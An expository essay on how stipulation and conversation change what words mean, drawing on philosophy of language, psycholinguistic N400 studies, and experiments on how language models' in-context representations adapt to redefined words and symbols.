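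Pinder's account correctly implies that the speaker meant this, since he explained the word clearly and had good reason to expect people to understand. But his audience did not accept his proposal, and the account does not explain why the stipulation still changed what he asserted.

The example is more awkward for Shields, who holds that a stipulation takes effect only when the audience signals its agreement. He accepts that a writer is only attempting a stipulation until readers agree to it, and he leaves the details for later work. On this view, Pinder's stipulation never took effect for this audience, though it seems unfair to hold Pinder to a meaning he had expressly set aside. Shields could reply that he is describing what it takes to establish a shared rule, which does require agreement. A speaker can make clear what he is asserting without establishing a rule that binds anyone else.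 This seems right, but then the shared rule does not explain the change in what Pinder asserts.

Peet's account easily explains the case. An attentive listener would have known how Pinder was using the word, so the actual listeners' inattention gives them no good reason to hold him to the familiar sense. Peet also uses the example to argue against the idea that a stipulation works by changing the speakers' microlanguage, the temporary language of their conversation. These listeners have not changed how they use "Luddite" or how they expect Pinder to use it, yet his stipulation has succeeded.

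### A speaker whom the stipulation does not excuse

In Peet's other test case, a man tells a crowd that he will use a certain racial slur to mean lazy people who don't pay taxes. Then he looks at some members of the ethnic group the slur insults and says, using the slur, that people of this kind don't belong in the country. Peet holds that the announcement does not change what the man said, and that people can accurately report him as having said that members of that ethnic group don't belong there.

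Pinder might say that the man can't mean "lazy people who don't pay taxes", because he knows that nobody will interpret him that way. This reply works for an ordinary speaker, but the man may be deluded and sincerely expect people to accept his definition. Peet also imagines that the man's whole audience happens to accept it. The man has then proposed a speaker's meaning, and his audience has accepted it and understood what he intended. According to Peet, he has still asserted something racist.

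The lucky audience is a problem for Shields too, because if agreement is enough, the stipulation has succeeded. Peet suggests that Shields could say the audience accepted the definition without being entitled to. This would give the right answer, but Shields would then have to explain when an audience is entitled to accept a stipulation, and actual agreement would no longer be enough for a stipulation to succeed.

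Peet says that any reasonable audience would think the man was making a racist statement while trying to keep it deniable. Some words also have such strong associations that a speaker can't separate them from their usual meaning by announcing a definition. So there is more reason to hold him to the ordinary meaning than to the stipulated one. In a footnote, Peet allows that it is also fitting to hold the man to the claim about lazy people who don't pay taxes. The stipulation may therefore add that claim to what he asserts, but it does not excuse him from the racist one. Similarly, Deutsch says that during the minute in which "dog" means cats, the speaker says things about both animals.

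One could accept that the man did something wrong but disagree about what his words meant. Using a slur is offensive however the speaker defines it. We could say that with his lucky audience he asserted only something about people who don't pay taxes, and blame him for choosing that word to do it. Peet's evidence is that it seems accurate to report the man as having made a racist claim. But that judgement may reflect our disapproval of him, or our suspicion that he wasn't sincere, even though the story says he was. "Fish" is a better test of whether stipulation changes what people assert, because nobody has a moral reason to hold the speaker to either meaning.

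Peet also admits that there is no systematic way to weigh the reasons for holding a speaker to one use of a word over another. His account works well when a speaker clearly stipulates a meaning for a harmless word, because almost all the reasons favor the same use. When the announcement is vague, or when only half the audience could hear it, we can use the account to identify the relevant reasons, but it may not give an answer.

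### Why a stipulation lapses

If Peet tells a waiter the week after finishing his paper that the only seafood he enjoys is fish, "fish" will have its ordinary meaning, even if he has not cancelled his stipulation. Pinder can say that the original proposal covered only the paper. On Shields's account, a stipulation can in principle hold for every future conversation, but people are less likely to agree to a more ambitious one, and the waiter has not agreed to Peet's.

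Peet explains the lapse in terms of what people can reasonably expect. The waiter has never heard of the stipulation, so he should interpret "fish" in the usual way, and it is fitting to hold Peet to that meaning. The result is usually the same even if the waiter has read the paper. He may have forgotten the definition, and even if he remembers it, he probably won't think Peet expects him to.

This explanation does not depend on how much time has passed. A definition at the front of a long book can apply 400 pages later, because readers know the author is relying on it. A stipulation made over lunch may lapse when the talk turns to what to order. If two friends meet again after a year and one says, "Let's use 'fish' the way we did last time," the old stipulation is in force again.

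A newcomer can cause a problem even during the conversation. Suppose a guest arrives after the speaker has explained that he uses "fish" to include whales. She hears him say that fish is the only seafood he enjoys, so she leaves whale off his plate. The other guests would have had no excuse for this mistake, but she had good reason to take the word in its ordinary sense. Peet recognises that a stipulation can entitle different members of an audience to different assumptions about what the speaker means. If what the speaker asserts depended on those entitlements, we might have to say that he had made two assertions at once, or that he had told the newcomer one thing and everybody else another.

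## How word meanings shift in conversation without an announcement

People usually start using a word in a new way without announcing it, and their listeners work out what they mean. For example, two friends may end an evening calling a restaurant "the disaster", although neither proposed the name. Philosophers have given several accounts of what changes in such cases, and they disagree about whether the word's meaning does. Psychologists have watched strangers arrive at shared names for things, and recorded how the brain responds when a story overturns a word's usual associations.

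### The conversational score

David Lewis compared conversation to baseball in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). In baseball, the score determines which moves are correct. A conversation also has a kind of score, which includes what the participants take for granted, which things are most prominent, and how precisely everyone is speaking. But a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not thereby make it true that there have been four. In conversation, the score does tend to adjust so that whatever someone says is acceptable. Lewis called this accommodation. Roughly, the rule is:

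A remark may be acceptable only if some part of the score has a certain value. If that part does not yet have that value, it takes it on when the speaker makes the remark, within limits and as long as nobody objects.

Lewis imagines talking in a room with his cat Bruce, where "the cat" refers to Bruce. He then mentions another cat, who lives in New Zealand, and after a few sentences "the cat" refers to that one. If he then warns his listener that the cat is about to pounce, "the cat" refers to Bruce again. The referent has changed twice, but the phrase has followed the same rule throughout, referring to the most prominent cat. This resembles Kaplan's treatment of "I", whose character stays the same while its content varies.

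Accommodation also affects how strictly we speak. "France is hexagonal" is acceptable in casual conversation. If somebody then denies that Italy is boot-shaped, pointing out how it differs from a boot, the standards rise and the remark about France no longer seems true enough. Lewis noticed that standards are easier to raise in this way than to lower.

Accommodation can therefore explain many apparent changes of meaning as changes in the conversational score, but not cases where a speaker uses the wrong word altogether. Even on the loosest standard, "epitaph", which means an inscription on a tomb, doesn't apply to a descriptive phrase.

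### Prior and passing theories

Mrs Malaprop, in Richard Sheridan's play *The Rivals* (1775), boasts of "a nice derangement of epitaphs". She means a nice arrangement of epithets, and audiences understand her. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Davidson argues that such mistakes undermine a common view of what it is to know a language. On that view, speakers and hearers communicate using a system of meanings that they share and learned in advance.

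Davidson calls a person's way of interpreting a speaker a theory, because it has to cover indefinitely many sentences, though he doesn't think anyone consciously knows such a theory. The hearer's prior theory is how he is prepared to interpret the speaker before she speaks. His passing theory is how he actually interprets her. The speaker's prior theory is what she believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and her passing theory is the one she intends him to use. For Mrs Malaprop's phrase, the theories give these results:

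| | Prior theory | Passing theory |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Malaprop | A nice arrangement of epithets | A nice arrangement of epithets |
| A hearer who doesn't know her habits | A nice derangement of epitaphs | A nice arrangement of epithets |

The hearer notices that the ordinary meaning would be absurd, and the similar sound suggests what the speaker intended. He must then interpret her word "epitaph" in every context as he would interpret "epithet" from other people. If she says that she has two epitaphs for her nephew, he can conclude that she has at least one epithet for him. This is why Davidson thinks even one odd use of a word requires a whole theory.

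Communication succeeded because the speaker's and hearer's passing theories matched. But neither of them had learned the passing theory beforehand, and it may be useless for the next remark. They each had a prior theory beforehand, but they did not share it. Davidson concludes that nothing is both shared and learned in advance in the way philosophers and linguists have supposed a language to be.

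Davidson treats the temporary meanings as literal meanings of the words. On his view, when Donnellan told his readers "There's glory for you", his words, and not just Donnellan himself, meant that there was a nice knock-down argument. But not every mistake changes a word's meaning. If Jones says "Smith's murderer is insane" about a man who is innocent, Jones has referred to that man, but his words still refer to whoever murdered Smith. Davidson's view therefore leaves room for Kripke's distinction between speaker's reference and semantic reference.

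Someone could apply that distinction to Mrs Malaprop too, and say that she meant epithets but her words didn't mean that. If a friend showed her a dictionary, she would probably admit she had used the wrong word. Davidson accepts that she made this mistake, but he doesn't find it philosophically interesting, because it concerns only what a dictionary or a panel of experts would say. He wants to know what words mean as a particular speaker uses them on a particular occasion.

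Peet gives the example of Theo, who mixes up Sweden and Denmark. Suppose Theo's friend knows this and correctly takes "Denmark" to mean Sweden. Davidson's account implies that Theo's word referred to Sweden on that occasion. But on Peet's account, Theo may still have asserted something false about Denmark, because we can hold speakers to the ordinary meanings of their words even when we know what they had in mind.

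### Microlanguages

The philosopher Josh Armstrong agrees with Davidson that hearers often understand words in senses they have not met before. But in *The Problem of Lexical Innovation* (2016), he argues that shared conventions can still determine meaning, because speakers can change them very quickly, either by adding a new word or by revising the meaning of an old one.

An example from the psychologists Eve and Herbert Clark shows how a word's meaning might shift without an announcement. A speaker says that a boy "porched" the newspaper. A hearer who has never come across the verb knows what a porch is and how people deliver newspapers, so she works out that he left the paper on the porch. If the speaker then complains that the boy never porches it when it rains, the hearer does not need to work out the meaning again. On Armstrong's account, the verb has joined the conventions the two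 of them share.

In *Living Words*, Ludlow (2014) holds that ordinary words change in the same way. He thinks we build small, temporary languages, which he calls microlanguages, as we talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* distinguishes his claim that a word's meaning leaves a great deal open from his claim that it does so to let people settle the details differently in each conversation. For example, the meaning of "athlete" doesn't determine whether it applies to a racehorse. Two people discussing the greatest athletes of the century may include horses without deciding to, or they may argue about it. Ludlow calls such adjustments modulations, and thinks we can have good reasons for preferring one to another.

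Ludlow's view goes further than Lewis's, because the meaning of "athlete" itself changes and not just some other feature of the conversation. It also raises a technical problem. Many philosophers explain a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it is true, which they derive from the meanings of its words. As Collins points out, we would naturally expect sentences to be only as stable as their words, yet Ludlow wants to combine constantly changing words with a traditional theory of truth conditions. He can do so by letting the theory's own vocabulary vary too. "Secretariat is an athlete" is then true if and only if Secretariat is an athlete, where the second "athlete" has whatever meaning it has in the conversation. This avoids a contradiction, but it does not explain how a particular conversation gives the word its meaning.

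### Arguing about a word by using it

In a nineteenth-century court case, an inspector and an oil merchant disagreed about whether whale oil counted as fish oil, which determined whether the merchant had to pay a charge on it. Chao's *Metalinguistic Negotiation and its Limits* takes the case from Mark Sainsbury. Both men knew that whales are air-breathing mammals, but the inspector called all sea creatures "fish", while the merchant refused to apply the word to mammals. If they meant different things by "fish", the inspector could truly say "Whales are fish" and the merchant could truly say "Whales are not fish", so it might seem that they had nothing to disagree about.

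David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people can disagree even when what they literally say is compatible. Suppose someone says that Sally was able to solve the last problem on a test, suggesting that she solved it. Another person replies that Sally left before she got that far. Both statements could be true, but the second conflicts with what the first speaker suggested. Similarly, the inspector and the merchant each suggested a way of using "fish" by using it that way, and they could not both get what they wanted. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people dispute how to use a word by using it rather than by talking about it.

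Unlike a misunderstanding, such a dispute can continue after both people have explained what they mean. The inspector and the merchant had a reason to keep arguing because money depended on the outcome. Similarly, people may argue about the meaning of "marriage" because laws contain the word, and privately agreeing to use two different words would not settle who is allowed to marry.

This explanation doesn't apply to every disagreement, since some aren't about words. When a student tells a flat-Earther that the Earth isn't flat, the two disagree about the planet. Chao distinguishes the cases by asking which belief depends on the other. The student thinks we shouldn't use "Earth" for something flat because she believes that the Earth is not flat. In the whale case, according to Chao, the merchant's belief that mammals are not fish depends on how he uses "fish".

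That diagnosis is open to doubt. The jury heard from anatomists, who presumably thought their knowledge of whales was relevant to whether whales were fish. If "fish" works like "water" in Putnam's account, the merchant and the inspector meant the same thing by it. The merchant may then have had good scientific grounds for his view, and the inspector may have been wrong about fish.

Cappelen has objected that people in these disputes don't usually believe they are arguing about words. Chao replies that speakers start by assuming they mean the same thing, and discover otherwise only as the conversation goes on. This explains why they might not realise at first that they are arguing about words, but it is a weaker explanation when they have heard each other's definitions and still insist that they are arguing about whales.

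### How two people settle on a name

Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs studied how people develop shared names in *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986). They gave each of eight pairs of students two identical sets of twelve cards, each card showing an abstract figure made from geometric shapes. A screen hid the partners' cards from each other. One partner, the director, described the figures so that the other, the matcher, could put them in the same order. Each pair did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

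The directors used an average of about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the sixth. One director first described a figure as like a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end she called it "the ice skater". The matchers helped by asking questions, suggesting descriptions and showing when they had understood. Once both partners had accepted a description, they usually kept it and then shortened it. Robert Hawkins, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman found the same shortening in 2020 when pairs typed messages online.

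A director might use fewer words merely because she had become more practised. In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark looked at which words people chose when they could have used a simpler one. Participants matched pictures of everyday objects. When a set contained only one shoe, directors could call it "the shoe", but when there were several, they needed a more specific name, such as "the pennyloafer". When a later set had only one shoe again, directors often kept saying "pennyloafer", especially if they had used the name many times. They were more likely to return to "shoe" with a new partner. Brennan and Clark concluded that partners make a "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement to think about an object in a certain way.

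Later experiments tested whether listeners also connect such names with particular partners. Charles Metzing and Susan Brennan found in 2003 that listeners were slower to find an object when the partner who had established a name for it used a different one. The delay was smaller when a new partner used that different name. But Edmundo Kronmüller and Dale Barr reported in 2007 that an unfamiliar name slowed listeners at first no matter who said it, and that the speaker's identity made a difference only later. Some of the effect may therefore come from remembering the old name rather than from a sense of agreement with a particular person.

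### What may have stayed the same

An externalist can accept all these findings and deny that any word changed its reference. Both "shoe" and "pennyloafer" applied to the shoe in the picture before the experiment began, and the partners only changed which word they used. The experiment is good evidence about how people choose words, but it isn't an example of a word gaining a new meaning.

The ice skater is a better candidate. The figure was not literally an ice skater, so an externalist could say that the phrase had only speaker's reference. The director was using a description to direct her partner's attention to a card, much as Donnellan's party guest did with "the man drinking a martini". This seems right for the first round, when the director said only that the figure looked like a skater. By the sixth round, the pair were using the phrase more like a name. If a newcomer had objected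 that the figure looked like a chicken, the director could have answered that it was still the one they called the ice skater. The pair had given the phrase an additional use, as the gardener did when she named her hedgehog "Napoleon", and "ice skater" still applied to skaters.

Cappelen also makes the externalist's objection against metalinguistic negotiation. On his view, neither the inspector nor the merchant controlled what "fish" referred to, however long they argued. Chao replies that a negotiation directly affects only what people believe and presuppose about a word, but if enough of them change how they use it, this may eventually help to change its meaning. Chao thus concedes most of the objection about single conversations, and comes close to Koch's view that groups can change meanings deliberately but slowly.

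Ludlow concedes less, although he is an externalist himself. He thinks speakers have some control over meaning and that this is compatible with externalism, because they can affect which outside facts a word's reference depends on. For example, two cooks might come to use "salt" for anything that makes food taste salty, while two chemists use it for a large family of compounds. Neither pair decides what belongs in the category, and either could be wrong about a particular powder. But the powder's chemical structure matters to the chemists' use of the word in a way it doesn't to the cooks'.

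This reply shows that a word's reference could change within a conversation even if externalism is true. We would still need evidence that it had changed in a given case. The cooks might be using "salt" loosely and, if asked, agree that a salt substitute isn't really salt. A speaker who takes back what she said was probably relying on the ordinary meaning. If she instead explains that she was talking about anything that tastes salty, and her listener had understood her that way, there is a better case for a new meaning.

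### The peanut in love

Some psychologists record brain responses instead of asking people what they mean. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up the N400, a change in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is usually larger when the word fits poorly with what came before. *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (Nieuwland and Van Berkum, 2006) used the N400 to test whether a story can override a basic fact about a word, such as that "peanut" stands for something not alive.

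In their first experiment, Dutch students listened to 60 stories, half of which had an inanimate object as a character. In one, a yacht with emotional problems visits a psychotherapist. Other students heard the same story about a sailor. The recordings from 24 students were clean enough to analyse. In the first sentence, words like "yacht" produced a larger N400 than words like "sailor" (p = .024). The difference was not significant in the third sentence (p = .667) or the fifth (p = .761). The verb before the noun, such as "consoled", still caused some difficulty in the third sentence of the stories about objects, but not in the fifth. The listeners seem to have needed a few sentences to get used to an object with emotions.

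People may also have shown no difference because they had heard "yacht" so often that they stopped reacting, or because they had stopped paying attention to a silly story. The second experiment makes both explanations unlikely. Forty-two students heard 60 stories about objects that behaved like people. In the best-known one, a woman sees a peanut dancing and singing about a girl he has just met. The fifth sentence described the peanut as either "salted" or "in love", neither of which had appeared before. "Salted" produced the larger N400, although it is the more natural description of a peanut, and the difference was highly significant.

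Nieuwland and Van Berkum studied how quickly context affects comprehension. Some theories hold that listeners first work out what a sentence means on its own and only then relate it to the story. If so, "in love" should have caused more difficulty at first, whatever the story was about. The results are evidence against these theories. They do not show that "peanut" had acquired a new meaning, and Nieuwland and Van Berkum did not claim that it had. The second experiment recorded responses to "salted" and "in love", not to "peanut".

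The story makes more sense if "peanut" kept its meaning. Almost all the listeners said they had imagined the objects as cartoon characters, so the peanut would have been a peanut with a personality and perhaps a face. They had learned something surprising about a fictional peanut, as we might about a real person. The story's last line, where the peanut is seeing a little almond, would not be funny if "peanut" now meant a man. One listener did report taking the objects' names as nicknames for people, so for that listener "the peanut" had a different referent. We cannot tell from the average response which interpretation a given listener had in mind.

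The N400 is also a poor guide to meaning in other ways. Mankowitz (2023), in *Category Mistakes Electrified*, reviews experiments in which it increased although nothing was wrong with the sentence's meaning. Dutch trains are yellow, and Dutch readers showed a larger N400 at "white" in "The Dutch trains are white" than at "yellow" in the true sentence. The effect was only slightly larger for "sour", which makes the sentence absurd. "The bill was due at the end of the hour" also produces a larger N400 than the same sentence ending in "month", just because "hour" is less expected. But "eat" in "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam" did not significantly increase the N400, although eggs obviously can't eat. It instead affected a later response that researchers usually connect with grammar.

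Researchers also disagree about what the N400 measures. It may reflect the effort of retrieving a word from memory, fitting it into an interpretation, or both. Another proposal is that it reflects how improbable the word seemed beforehand. On any of these views, "salted" could be difficult because of what the listener expected to hear about the peanut.

Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, tried to reproduce the result using only statistics about which words occur together. They gave the original Dutch stories to six language models and calculated each final word's surprisal, which is higher when the model finds the word less probable:

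surprisal(w) = −log P(w | the preceding text)

Without the rest of the story, all six models assigned higher probability to words like "salted" than to words like "in love". With the story, two models assigned significantly higher probability to "in love", matching the human listeners' preference, and the other four no longer showed a significant difference. So the reversal does not depend on having seen a peanut or knowing what love is like, though most of the models did not fully reproduce it.

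They then tried a simpler method, using three sets of word vectors. In each set, a word has one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text. For each story, they averaged the vectors of the earlier words and measured the average's distance from "salted" and from "in love". Two of the three sets showed the same reversal as the human listeners, presumably because words such as "singing", "crazy" and "cute" are closer to "in love" than to "salted".

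Human comprehension may well involve more than this. Van Berkum (2008) argued from other experiments that a story's effect on the N400 does not come only from associations between individual words. Michaelov and his colleagues agree that people may build a detailed picture of a story's events, and their comparison covers only the direction of the effect, not how its size varies across listeners or stories. But the vectors for "peanut", "salted" and "in love" were the same before and after the story. The reversal can therefore occur without any change in how individual words are represented, which makes it weak evidence that any of their meanings has changed.

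## How context changes a language model's representation of a word

Unlike the fixed word vectors in the last test, a language model's activations for a word depend on the earlier text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how much a long text can change these activations. Their paper's title, *ICLR*, stands for "in-context learning of representations". "In-context" means that the model learns from the text it is given while its weights stay fixed.

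They give the example of telling a model that a company has announced a new product called "strawberry". Ideally, the model would then stop representing the word as the name of a fruit. Conceptual role semantics, the view that a word's meaning is its role in inference and thought, inspired their experiments. They gave familiar words an arbitrary new role and looked for a matching change in the model's activations.

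### Tracing a graph

The researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk over the grid, moving one square up, down, left or right at each step and writing down the word they landed on. They gave the resulting long list of words, with no mention of a grid, to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, and had it predict the next word. Any neighbour of the last word was a valid answer. They also tried a honeycomb of 30 words and a ring of 10. For the ring, they listed random pairs of neighbours instead of taking a walk.

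A word such as "apple" appears many times in the list, with different activations each time. For each layer, the researchers averaged each distinct word's activations over the most recent 50 words. Each average consists of thousands of numbers, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting the averages along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional map of the words.

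The map looked nothing like the grid when the list was short, but when the list was long enough, the words in layer 26 formed a recognisable, slightly uneven copy of it. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as we might expect of two fruits, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as they were on the ring. Four other models from Meta and Google gave similar results.

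### Dirichlet energy

A map of two components can mislead, because it leaves out all the others. Park and colleagues therefore also calculated a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours on the graph have similar activations:

E = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the graph is a path A–B–C and each word's activation is a single number. If A, B and C are at 0, 2 and 1, the squared distance is 4 between A and B and 1 between B and C. The formula counts each edge in both directions, so the energy is 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. If A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 2, in the same order as on the path, both squared distances are 1 and the energy is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4.

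The energy would be zero if every word had the same activations, but then the activations would not distinguish the words. The researchers checked for this by rescaling the activations to have a fixed amount of variation, and got similar but noisier results. Dividing the energy by the total over all pairs of words, neighbours or not, would also address the problem. That total is 12 for both arrangements of A, B and C, so their scores would be 0.83 and 0.33.

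As the list grew longer, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues suggest that the model in effect searches for the arrangement with the lowest energy. They prove that if the activations minimise the energy without all becoming the same, the first two components will match a standard method of drawing the graph. The match was close for the grid and the ring, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 (1 would be perfect), and weaker for the honeycomb, at about 0.75. The proof explains why the maps look like the graphs, but the activations could reach a low energy without any search.

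The researchers also tested whether the map affects the model's predictions. They altered the activations for the last word in the list so that their first two components matched those of a different word. If the map matters, the model should then predict neighbours of that other word. On the ring, its top prediction was one of those neighbours 61% of the time, compared with 20% when the researchers changed nothing and 17% when they made a random change. Altering three components raised the figure to 77%. On the grid, the figures were 57% with two components and 68% with three. The components therefore influence the model's predictions but don't fully determine them.

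### Whether the model only remembers pairs of words

The model might have predicted valid neighbours just by remembering which words had appeared side by side. With perfect memory, it would succeed whenever the current word had appeared before. For a graph of n words, the chance that a given word has appeared in a list of length l is roughly

P(seen) = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For a ring of 50 words, this is about 64% when l is 50 and 87% when l is 100. Park and colleagues also calculated the chance of seeing a word twice, in case the model needed that. Llama's accuracy followed neither curve. It rose slowly at first and then much faster, and on large honeycombs it was generally lower than both.

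This rules out perfect memory, but the model could still be relying on imperfect memory. A model that needed to see a pair many times before recalling it would match neither curve.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply from 2026, offers an explanation of this kind. An induction circuit is a group of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry out attention. When a word appears again in a text, these heads together predict the word that followed it earlier. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so this rule gives valid answers without any map of the graph. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model performed substantially worse.

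Induction circuits may even produce the map as a side effect. To follow the rule, the model has to record at each position which word came just before. In a random walk that word is always a neighbour, so a word's average activations will contain a trace of each of its neighbours. Suppose A, B and C lie on a path in that order, and their vectors start out perpendicular and of length 1, so the squared distance between any two is 2. If every position adds half the vector of the word before it, the squared distance between the average vectors for A and B falls to 0.875, as does that between B and C. The squared distance between A and C is still 2. Neighbours have therefore moved closer together without any part of the model computing the shape of the path.

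The researchers' test of altering the components doesn't settle the matter, because the change might make an induction circuit look up the wrong word. The circuit has to identify the current word before it can look up what came after it. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, reproduces the map and tries to reconcile the two explanations. Both sides agree that the activations come to reflect the graph, but they disagree about how this happens and whether the model needs it to make its predictions.

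### Days of the week

Earlier research found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, in their usual order. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a shuffled order around a new circle, so that Monday might be next to Thursday and Saturday, and gave Llama a list of neighbouring pairs.

In layer 21, the first two components still showed the usual order of the week, while the third and fourth showed the new order. As the list grew, the energy of the new ring fell in the third and fourth components. The model at first predicted days that are adjacent in an ordinary week, but it soon did this less, and after enough pairs it mostly followed the new order.

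The ordinary order was therefore still the most prominent pattern in the activations when the model's answers no longer followed it. Principal components are ranked by how much of the variation they account for, which does not show how much they affect the answers, so a researcher who had plotted only the first two might have concluded that the list had changed nothing. The model also seems to have added the new order without losing the old one, much as a person who learns a code based on shuffled weekdays still knows that Tuesday comes after Monday.

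### Representations that a model does not use

When a word acquires a new role in a conversation, we expect a competent speaker to be able to use it in more than one way. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. In the paper's terms, a representation is deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. Otherwise it is inert, even if a researcher can read it from the activations. A representation is flexibly deployable if it also plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that produced it.

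The study used four models whose weights are public: three versions of Google's Gemma 3 and OLMo-2-13b. The words were arranged in grids or lines of 16 or 25. The activations generally came to match these graphs, as in the earlier study.

In the first experiment, the researchers changed only where the list appeared. In one version, the list was the beginning of the model's own reply, so the model just had to continue it. In the other, the list was in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word, and several formatting tokens separated the list from the model's answer. The models reliably gave a valid word in the first version but had difficulty in the second, even with longer lists. The activations matched the graph about equally well in both versions, if anything slightly better in the second.

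In the second experiment, the models received the list and then several examples that paired one word with another according to a rule, such as "move two rows down the grid". Their new task was to apply the rule to a word that was not in the examples. In one grid, the correct answer for "city" was "wing". The words were arranged at random, so the models could find the rule only by using the layout.

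All four models did poorly. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for moving one or two rows down the four-by-four grid. Guessing one of the word's neighbours would give 33% on the one-row rule. For the two-row rule, a model could score 33% without using the grid, by picking a word that had not appeared in an example. The six examples in that prompt used 12 of the 16 words, which left the word in the question and three others, one of which was the answer. A score of 40% is therefore weak evidence that the models used the layout.

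When the researchers instead gave each word's coordinates explicitly, the models usually did much better, and some scored over 75% on the four-by-four grid, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The new arrangement had partly faded once the text moved on from the random walk, since the models' activations matched the grid less well when the same words appeared in the examples.

These results fit the induction explanation quite well. A circuit that recalls which word came next helps a model continue a list, but it doesn't supply the position of a word two rows away. The results also show why a representation can be called "inert" only relative to a context. It might help a model continue the list but do nothing when the same model has to answer a question about the grid.

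Lepori and colleagues also gave the second task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given explicit coordinates, both Gemini models scored at or near 100%, so they too could follow the rule. When the researchers asked them to describe the structure behind a random walk, both often recognised a grid of the right size. A description counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places.

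The reasoning models scored higher, but not perfectly, when told the size of the grid and that the examples paired one position with another. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when the researchers limited its step-by-step reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better without any. These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. The researchers could not inspect the activations of GPT-5 or Gemini, so we don't know whether those models formed a map and failed to use it or never formed one.

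### Redefining a familiar symbol

Some researchers have told models outright that a symbol has a new meaning, whereas the model in a graph-tracing experiment is not told that "apple" has a new role. In one task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), submitted by Xudong Shen, the model is instructed to redefine π as 462 and then choose 4 or 3 as its first digit. The smallest model in every family did better than chance, but more than half of the largest models performed at or below chance.

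*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested language models on code in the programming language Python that swaps two names. Normally, "print" displays something and "len" gives its length. After a single line of code swaps them, "print" gives a length when the program runs, so the stipulation has clearly succeeded. The models still tended to use the names in the ordinary way.

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 19 models in *Pitfalls of Scale*. They redefined a set of units and 15 constants, including π and the speed of light. For example, they might redefine a minute as 100 seconds and ask how many seconds there are in two minutes. Some prompts gave π a new value, such as 4.5, 500 or −10. Others gave it the value of another constant, such as Planck's constant, a tiny number from quantum physics. The questions about constants ranged from naming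 the first digit, through simple calculations such as multiplying π by 3, to problems with several steps. The researchers called an answer "anchored" if it was wrong under the new definition but would have been correct under the original one.

On multi-step problems, larger models often gave more anchored answers. The table shows the results for the most extreme redefinitions when models answered in their own words.

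| Model | Correct before redefinition | Anchored after a new value | Anchored after a swap with another constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53% | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 80% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 405B | 73% | 27% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67% | 20% | 47% |
| Mistral Large | 53% | 53% | 73% |

Each percentage is based on only 15 questions, so the difference between 13% and 27% is two answers. Small models also have fewer chances to give an anchored answer, because they often can't solve the original problem. This doesn't fully explain the results, since Llama 405B solved slightly fewer of the original problems than Llama 70B but gave more anchored answers.

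Some of these questions are also poor tests of whether a model has accepted a stipulation. One prompt redefines π as −10 and asks for the Earth's surface area. Putting −10 into the usual formula gives about −1.6 billion square kilometres, and Stringli and colleagues would count the true area as anchored. But giving the symbol "π" a new referent does not change the size of the Earth. The formula, as now written, simply no longer gives the area of a sphere, so a model that gives the true area may have understood the stipulation. The negative answer would be right if the instruction meant "suppose that the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter were −10", which is a different request.

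Asking for the first digit avoids this problem because the question is about the symbol's current value. When constants were given the most extreme new values, the rate of anchored answers to the easiest questions did not rise with model size. It was 0%, 7% and 0% for the three Llama models, and 33% for all three Mistral models. Swapping constants was harder for the models. Mistral Large gave anchored answers to 67% of the easiest questions, compared with 33% for Mistral 7B, but the Llama models again showed no steady increase with size.

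Models can therefore often follow a stipulation when the question depends directly on it, but not reliably. The newest model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode, gave no anchored answers to the easiest questions after a new value was stipulated, but gave them a third of the time after a swap. These experiments recorded only the models' answers, so we cannot infer from them what happened to the activations for "π".

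### Symbols that get their values from context

A familiar symbol's old associations may interfere with a new definition. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, avoided this by training a small transformer from scratch on letters with no fixed meaning. The letters stood for elements of mathematical groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give a third, like adding hours on a clock face. Each training text contained 200 facts such as "ab = c". The researchers assigned the letters to elements at random for each text, so a letter's value was fixed only within that text.

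The model learned to complete new facts with nearly perfect accuracy, even when the text contained neither the same fact nor its reverse. It needed more facts for larger groups, and it could handle some groups that were not in its training data.

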